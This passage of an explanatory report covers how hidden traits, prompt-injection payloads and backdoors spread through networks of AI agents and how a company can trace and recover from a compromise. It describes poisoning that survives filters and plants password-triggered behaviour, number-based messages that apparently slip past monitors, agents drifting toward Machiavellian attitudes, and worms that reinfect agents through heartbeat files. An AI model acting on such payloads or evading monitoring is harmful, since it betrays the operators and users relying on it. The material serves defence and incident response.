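This is tiny, but over 10,000 responses it adds up to about 200. In their experiments, an example's gap was only weakly correlated with its immediate effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). But when they trained students on groups of examples with different gaps, the correlation between the gap and the total change after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85.

### Influence through messages alone

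These experiments all change the student's weights, but a related effect, subliminal prompting, works through the context. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tried every three-digit number in a Qwen model's system prompt and found, for example, that telling the model to love 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They then linked six agents in a chain and told the first to spread its love of a chosen number. No message in the conversations they analysed mentioned the animal.

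After these conversations, the last agent named the lion about three times as often as the untouched model. Conversations about random numbers also changed the agents' preferences, so they are a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the increase at the last agent was about twofold on average. The chosen numbers had a significantly larger effect than random ones for nearly every animal tested at the first three agents, but for only three of ten animals at the last agent.

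The effect on honesty was much smaller. The last agent in a chain of three correctly answered 73.3% of questions about common misconceptions when the number was chosen to make the first agent less truthful, and 74.6% when it was chosen to make the first agent more truthful. The model scored 78.7% with a neutral prompt and no conversation, so most of the loss came from the conversation itself rather than the choice of number.

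Weckbecker and colleagues say that Thought Virus evades both paraphrasing and monitoring, but their main experiments don't test it against either. A monitor for irrelevant text might flag a coding agent's praise of the number 613, but it couldn't determine what the number was for. The self-copying instructions that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, by contrast, spell out their purpose.

Agents can also change each other's behaviour without hidden signals. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play more than 3,500 games in which each could cooperate with the others or exploit them. Before and after, an agent with default instructions answered yes-or-no questions about its values. The table shows how much its rate of agreement with Machiavellian statements changed, in percentage points.

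| Model | Three default players | One default, one benevolent and one malicious player | Same mix, with the system prompt repeated | Same mix, with the prompt and the model's own traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

DeepSeek and Llama clearly picked up worse attitudes, and a malicious player increased the effect. But DeepSeek changed even without one, so the game itself must explain part of the effect. The other two models hardly changed or improved. The results come from questionnaires, which may not predict what an agent would do in a real task.

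Repeating the system prompt often made matters worse. This may be because the prompt began by calling the agent "a competitive game player", so an agent with more cautious instructions might respond differently. It helped to add statements that the model had agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness. A harness could add such statements without access to the weights.

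A message stops influencing an agent when the harness clears the context, unless the agent has saved the message in a file. Training on the conversation could make the influence last longer. If the company fine-tunes the parent on what a biased child wrote, the child acts as a prompted teacher, as in the number experiments.

### Which defences work

Extensive tests show that content filters don't stop subliminal learning. The original experiment filtered out everything but numbers, and no single 7 in the example above would look suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) designed a poisoning attack based on subliminal learning that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They report that even a defender who knows exactly how they added the poison can't filter it out, and that the attack can plant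 behaviour triggered by a password. Filters are still worth using against openly harmful examples.

Using a different base model for the student works much better against ordinary subliminal learning. Liu and colleagues tested all pairings of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The student named owls 7% to 29% of the time when it shared a base with the teacher, and 0.8% to 2.1% of the time when the bases differed. Malicious answers stayed below 1% in every mixed pairing. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with letter counting. A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for one trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers.

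However, Draganov and colleagues say their attack works regardless of which model produces the data and which model trains on it. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Dang, Xie and Younis in which unsafe behaviour passed between model families through filtered records of agents' actions. Running the children on a different base model from their parent therefore protects better against accidental transfer than against a deliberate attack, and the company would lose the convenience of using copies.

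Mixing in clean data should help, but there is little evidence on how much. Vir and Bhatnagar, Liu and colleagues, and Dubiński and colleagues all trained their affected students entirely on the teacher's outputs. If one of the 84 descendants in the migration were compromised and each contributed the same amount of data, 1.2% of the data would come from the compromised one. In the example with 7s and 3s, a student that matched the whole dataset would then write 7 only 50.12% of the time. But if one bad web page had affected all 84, none of the outputs would be clean. Draganov and colleagues mixed their poisoned data into an otherwise harmless dataset, so a deliberate attack can survive some dilution.

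Controls during training have given the best results so far, though only for known traits. Liu and colleagues measured a trait by the probabilities the student gave to a fixed set of test answers, and penalised the student whenever this measurement left a narrow range. With Qwen, this cut the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7% and malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In the preference tests with Llama, accuracy fell by about four percentage points. A more general control, which penalises any departure from the original model, reduced Qwen's malicious answers by a similar amount but lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

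The company would have to guess which traits to measure. It could reasonably choose malicious answers and obedience to injected instructions, but it would probably miss a preference for one supplier's software. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the control might fail if an attacker adapts to it or training runs longer.

Training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter is another possible control. Nief and colleagues measured it only on simple preferences in small models, so relying on it would be unwise.

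Behavioural tests after training have the same limits as tests of merged models. A test would miss the French backdoor unless its prompts contained female names. The tests also need to use the system prompt and tools the parent will have in real work. The student that named wolves 97.9% of the time under one system prompt did so only 0.9% under another.

Examining a model's internal activity may reveal traits that nobody thought to test for. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that comparing this activity before and after training can expose the implanted behaviour. The evidence comes from models' preferences for particular animals, which are much simpler than the behaviour an attacker would want.

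The company may also be able to examine the data before training the parent on it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that approximately recovers the teacher's hidden prompt from its outputs. It works even when the student learns nothing from those outputs, as happened with two Llama models. If SALVE also worked on code and reports, the company could use it to check a child's outputs for signs of a prompt injection.

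## Finding every affected copy and restoring the system

Suppose one of these checks shows that a first-level agent in the migration has been following a stranger's instructions. Stopping that agent does not stop its children, delete its notes from shared files, or remove its influence from any weights that its parent trained or merged. The company has to find and remove everything that came from the agent, without bringing the attack back from backups.

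### The order of work

A sensible recovery has eight steps:

1. Detect the compromise and note the earliest sign of it.
2. Stop new spawning, so that the list of suspects doesn't grow while people work through it.
3. Revoke the suspects' credentials and block renewals, because an agent that is still running could otherwise replace a token when it expired.
4. Isolate the suspects by closing their outgoing connections, turning off automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only.
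5. Trace what the compromised agent wrote, sent and spawned, and what other agents made from it.
6. Clean or discard every affected context, memory file, piece of code and set of weights.
7. Restore from copies that predate the compromise, and return permissions gradually.
8. Watch for the payload's return.

Revocation and isolation come before tracing because they work even when nobody knows where the payload is or what triggers it, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, advises making forensic copies before containment. The two approaches are compatible because closing a network connection destroys little evidence. Ending a process destroys much more because parts of an agent's context may exist only in the machine's memory. The company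 should therefore cut the connections, pause the agents, copy their state, and only then shut them down.

Backups need to include more than the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also lists startup prompts, skills, plugins, conversation templates, memory databases and policy settings, and warns that comparing weights alone can miss the places where a compromise is most likely to be hidden. It adds that an attacker may try to destroy the backups. Ordinary agents should have no access to the accounts that manage backups and no way to make old copies expire in bulk, and at least one copy should be offline or under separate administration.

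The company might want agents to do the recovery work. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of agents that investigate computers after a break-in, found that the agents tend to apply the obvious first fix and rarely complete the rest. *AIR* (2026) builds containment and recovery into the agent's own loop. This may work for an honest agent that has made a mistake, but it depends partly on the quality of the agent's reasoning, which a prompt injection corrupts.

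### What a lineage record must hold

Tracing affected copies depends on a lineage record, started before the attack, that shows which agent, file or set of weights came from which.

| Item | What to record | What an investigator can then find |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The agent's identity, parent, start and end times, and every file, message and memory that the harness loaded | Which agents saw the payload |
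| Memory file | The writer, time and original source of each entry, the text in the writer's context, and every later read | Which memories came from hostile text, and who used them |
| Code | Who proposed and approved each change, which version it replaced, and where each build is running | Which programs to rebuild |
| Weights | Hashes of the base model and each contribution, the merge method and coefficients, the training data by contributor, and saved checkpoints | Which models to rebuild, and from what |

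*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) defines a signed memory entry with many of these fields. It records the writer, hashes of the original source and of the writer's context, a trust level, the time, and a list of parent entries. Each parent has a weight that estimates how much it influenced the new entry.

The list of parents is essential because an agent's own summary of a hostile page still carries a valid signature. In Ouyang and Hou's main tests, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of memory attack, while the full system stopped all three. The tests used scripted behaviour instead of a live model, so they don't show how accurately the system would estimate influence in practice.

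The system treats a link as strong only if its weight reaches a threshold. In one simulation, the weight shrinks by 30% with each step, giving 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would trace the attack for four steps and lose it at the fifth. For an investigation, it's safer to count everything in the writer's context as a parent. This flags more unaffected memories, but it avoids missing a compromised one because its influence was estimated wrongly.

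The record needs to include when agents read from memory as well as when they write to it. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes an agent whose memory moves into a shared store, where another agent later retrieves it. The two agents never exchange a message, so a log of messages and spawns would show no link between them. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each memory and which agents changed it, so investigators can isolate everything a given agent wrote, but they would still have to find the memories that other agents based on that material.

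An attacker who can edit the record can hide their activity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving agents no write access to logs and regularly comparing a registry of trusted agents with the agents actually running. In the migration, without this comparison, an unregistered agent would be missing from the family tree that investigators use.

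### Counting the suspects

The compromised first-level agent has 4 children and 16 grandchildren, so it and its descendants make 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 suspect agents. If it also wrote to a memory file that every agent reads, all 85 agents are suspect.

The figure of 21 is correct only if nothing has gone back up the tree. If the agent has already reported to the top agent, the top agent is suspect too, along with everything it has since sent to the other three branches.

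The time of the compromise can narrow either set. An agent is suspect if a chain of recorded transfers leads to it from the compromised agent. The transfers must be in chronological order, and the first must come after the compromise. A transfer can be a spawn, a message, a report, or a file that one agent wrote and another read.

Suppose the compromised agent spawned its children at 9:10, 9:20, 9:40 and 9:50, and each child soon spawned four of its own. The agent read the hostile web page at 9:30 and wrote to the shared memory at 9:45. After that, 12 agents loaded the memory, all of them in other branches. The agents sent no other messages, reports or files.

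The children from 9:10 and 9:20 started before the compromise, so they and their 8 children are clear. That leaves the agent itself, 2 children and 8 grandchildren, or 11 suspects by descent. The 12 agents that read the shared memory bring the total to 23.

| What the company knows | Suspects by descent | Suspects including the shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| The family tree, but no times or reads | 21 | 85 |
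| The compromise happened after 9:15, and who read the memory when | 16 | 28 |
| The compromise happened at 9:30, and who read the memory when | 11 | 23 |

If the time of the compromise is uncertain, the company should use the earliest possible time. The compromise may have happened weeks before the first visible damage, because a payload can sit in a file until something triggers it. The company also has to trace the outputs of agents that have already finished, since the code and memories they produced remain after they stop running.

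These counts are only as accurate as the record they are based on. In the Hugging Face incident, agents passed messages through a package store that nobody had intended as a channel, so checking only a log of the approved channels would have wrongly cleared many agents.

### How a payload returns after a session ends

Clearing an agent's context removes the payload only until the harness loads it from a file again. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) examines this kind of reinfection in three open-source agent frameworks, which it leaves unnamed while the developers work on fixes.

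One worm targets "heartbeat" files, where an agent keeps a list of things to check or do. The harness wakes the agent at regular intervals and loads the file. A payload in the file makes the agent post the payload to a shared channel, where other agents pick it up. Deleting the first agent's conversation doesn't stop the worm, because the payload is still in the file and the harness will load it again at the next interval.

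Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for stored files whose text can reach the model. It found 31 such files across the three frameworks. The harness loads 26 into the user's part of the context and 5 into the system prompt. In tests, models followed payloads in the user's part more often than those in the system prompt, but Zha and Wang report the rates only as "High" and "Lower".

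They conclude that position determines how dangerous a file is. Their comparison can't establish this, because the files also differ in purpose. Those in the user's part are mostly lists of tasks, which an agent is supposed to carry out, while those in the system prompt describe its identity, memory and rules. The result is compatible with the finding of Papadopoulos and colleagues that payloads spread best from a file in the system prompt, because that study compared that file with ones that agents often didn't read at all.

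After one message from the attacker, and with no further human action, the worm infected a chain of three agents in each framework and another chain that crossed between frameworks. It worked every time with both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are older, cheaper models, and the paper doesn't give the number of trials, so the 100% rate is weak evidence about current models.

When Zha and Wang turned off messaging in one framework, the payload stayed in the agent's files but couldn't spread. When they turned off file writing instead, it spread but didn't persist. Making storage read-only is therefore not enough to isolate agents that can still message each other.

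A cleaned agent can catch the worm again, so messaging should stay off until every suspect agent and every shared channel is clean. Monitoring afterwards has to last longer than the longest gap between loads of any file that could carry the worm. If the harness reads a file once a month, a week without signs of the worm doesn't show that the file is clean.

### Blocking re-entry

The paper's defence, RTW-A, tracks which files contain text from an untrusted source, or text that an agent wrote after reading such a source. It treats four cases differently:

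- The agent can't change files that define its identity and core rules. Only a trusted update from outside can.
- Once untrusted text enters an ordinary working file, the harness won't load that file into the context of an agent that still has dangerous powers. Ordinary software can still check the file and return a limited result, such as an error code.
- New memories go into quarantine. To leave it, a memory must fit a fixed form and meet limits on its source, scope, authority and lifetime.
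- After an agent reads outside material, the harness blocks its high-risk actions or requires approval for them. This lasts until the harness resets the context or something other than the model clears it.

Zha and Wang prove that no payload can enter a file, return to a context and then cause a high-risk action. Like Cai and colleagues' theorem on tools, the proof assumes that every relevant request passes through the check. It also covers only the version that denies high-risk actions outright. If a person can approve them, an attacker can try to deceive that person.

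In tests on one of the three frameworks, RTW-A blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated. They say it didn't disrupt legitimate work, but they report no measurements of usefulness or delay. It could disrupt the migration considerably, because the researchers count running shell commands and messaging other agents as high-risk. An agent that read one public bug report would need approval to run its tests or report to its parent.

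RTW-A would also be hard to introduce in the middle of an incident, because the harness would have no record of which existing files contained untrusted text. The company could treat every file changed since the earliest possible compromise as untrusted, and start the agents with clean copies from before that point.

### Revoked memories that agents still use

Some memory systems keep an outdated entry but mark it as invalid, which preserves evidence for an investigation. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark has any effect. They gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, then asked nine models to make decisions based on what the systems retrieved.

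Two systems, Graphiti and mem0, could return both policies. In every scenario, they ranked the revoked one higher, and the agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The harness passed only the text to the model, without indicating which policy was still in force.

The paper's summary says that no system enforces revocation by default, which is slightly too strong. By default, mem0 withheld entries marked as expired and returned them only after the researchers changed a setting. But when mem0 had to work out from ordinary text that a policy had changed, it didn't mark the old policy at all.

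Eight of the nine scenarios used an organisation's outdated rules and only one used a planted command, so the rates may differ for text planted by an attacker. A revocation log like the one Cai and colleagues propose would fail in the same way if the harness didn't check it before loading a memory. Moving suspect memories to a store that only investigators can read would be safer during cleaning.

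### What the company can undo

| What the agents exchanged | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Revoke it | Data the attacker copied and actions already taken |
| Message or report | Remove it from the context, or start a new session | Decisions and notes based on it |
| Memory file | Restore a version from before the compromise | Copies and summaries in other files |
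| Code or skill | Restore the old version and rebuild | Changes the code made while it ran |
| Merged weights | Subtract the contribution or repeat the merge | Later training that built on the merged model |
| Training on a child's outputs | Return to an earlier checkpoint | Other models trained on the affected one |

Subtraction removes a contribution exactly if the merge was a simple weighted sum and the company kept the task vector and its coefficient. In the earlier example, a base weight of 0.50 and task vectors of +0.30 and −0.10, each with a coefficient of 0.5, gave a merged weight of 0.60. If the second contributor was malicious, the company subtracts 0.5 × (−0.10) and gets 0.65, the weight it would have had if it had merged only the first contribution at the same coefficient.

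Subtracting a malicious change fails for methods in which one contribution affects how the merge treats the others. Suppose three contributors propose changes of +0.3, −0.2 and −0.2 to one weight, and one of the negative changes is malicious. TIES-Merging drops the +0.3 because the negative changes are larger in total. Without the malicious contributor, it would have kept the +0.3. Subtracting the malicious change can't restore the +0.3, so the company has to repeat the merge from the original parts.

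Training is harder to reverse because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A bad example at step 3,400 changes every later step, and no separate vector holds its effect. If training ran for 5,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000, the company would return to step 3,000 and lose 2,000 steps. It should then retrain without anything the suspect child produced, since filtering that output can miss hidden traits.

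The Coalition for Secure AI likewise recommends restoring a secure version of the model or retraining from a trusted baseline. It also advises tracking which user inputs enter the training data. Without a similar record for each child's outputs, the company wouldn't know which checkpoint was early enough to restore safely.

### Who may stop the network

Under Cai and colleagues' termination rule, no other agent may stop the top agent. The company therefore needs a way to stop the tree from outside if the top agent is compromised.

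An organization needs to decide who can take a model offline before anything goes wrong. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI incident can take weeks. It says every system should have a plan for that period before deployment. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal team advises.

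That chain is too slow for the first few minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In the migration, one person on call could also be allowed to stop all 85 agents without asking anyone. Restarting the agents or deleting their files should require more than one person, because mistakes in those steps are harder to correct.

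None of this gives the company authority over outside peers. If the library makers' agent sent the payload, the company can block that agent and warn its owners, but only the owners can shut it down.

Stopping healthy copies has a cost. Let p be the chance that an agent is compromised, h the cost of stopping it if it is healthy, and d the damage if it is compromised and keeps running. Stopping it is worthwhile when

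p × d > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (h + d)

If an interruption wastes $20 of work and a compromised agent could do $10,000 of damage, the company should stop any agent with more than a 0.2% chance of being compromised. This is a reason to pause all 85 until the company has traced the attack, especially because the healthy agents run on the same model and the same payload could compromise them. Pausing also preserves the agents' contexts, so most of their work can resume.

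Stopping the agents is harder to justify when people depend on them, for example to answer emergency calls. For such cases, the Australian Signals Directorate advises designing systems so that some functions keep working when others fail. If a stop is easy to trigger, an attacker can also halt the work by causing false alarms.

### Official guidance

There is still little guidance on recovering a whole network of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to prepare and test procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise" and to be able to return to known-good behaviour, but it doesn't explain how to trace an attack through spawned agents or merged weights. The Coalition for Secure AI gives more detailed steps, including playbooks for poisoned memories. It also suggests different containment measures for different designs, such as resetting the memory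 in systems that have it and disabling tools for agents.

NIST, the US standards institute, revised its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, in 2025. Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, still treats it as an open question which incidents would justify new guidance on AI.

Definitions of an incident also need work. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing ones don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm (Technology Policy Institute, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, 2026). *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for harm from misuse or malfunction. However, when an agent with valid permissions deletes a folder, the response team may not know for days whether the cause was a prompt injection or a mistake,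 so the first steps should be the same in both cases.

NIST is also preparing a set of security controls for agents. The controls will draw on more than 500 responses to a request for information, according to *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE.

A company can test its own recovery in the meantime. It could put a harmless marker in one agent's memory, let the migration run for an hour, and ask the response team to find every copy of it using only the lineage record. A separate search of all the files would show how many copies the team missed.
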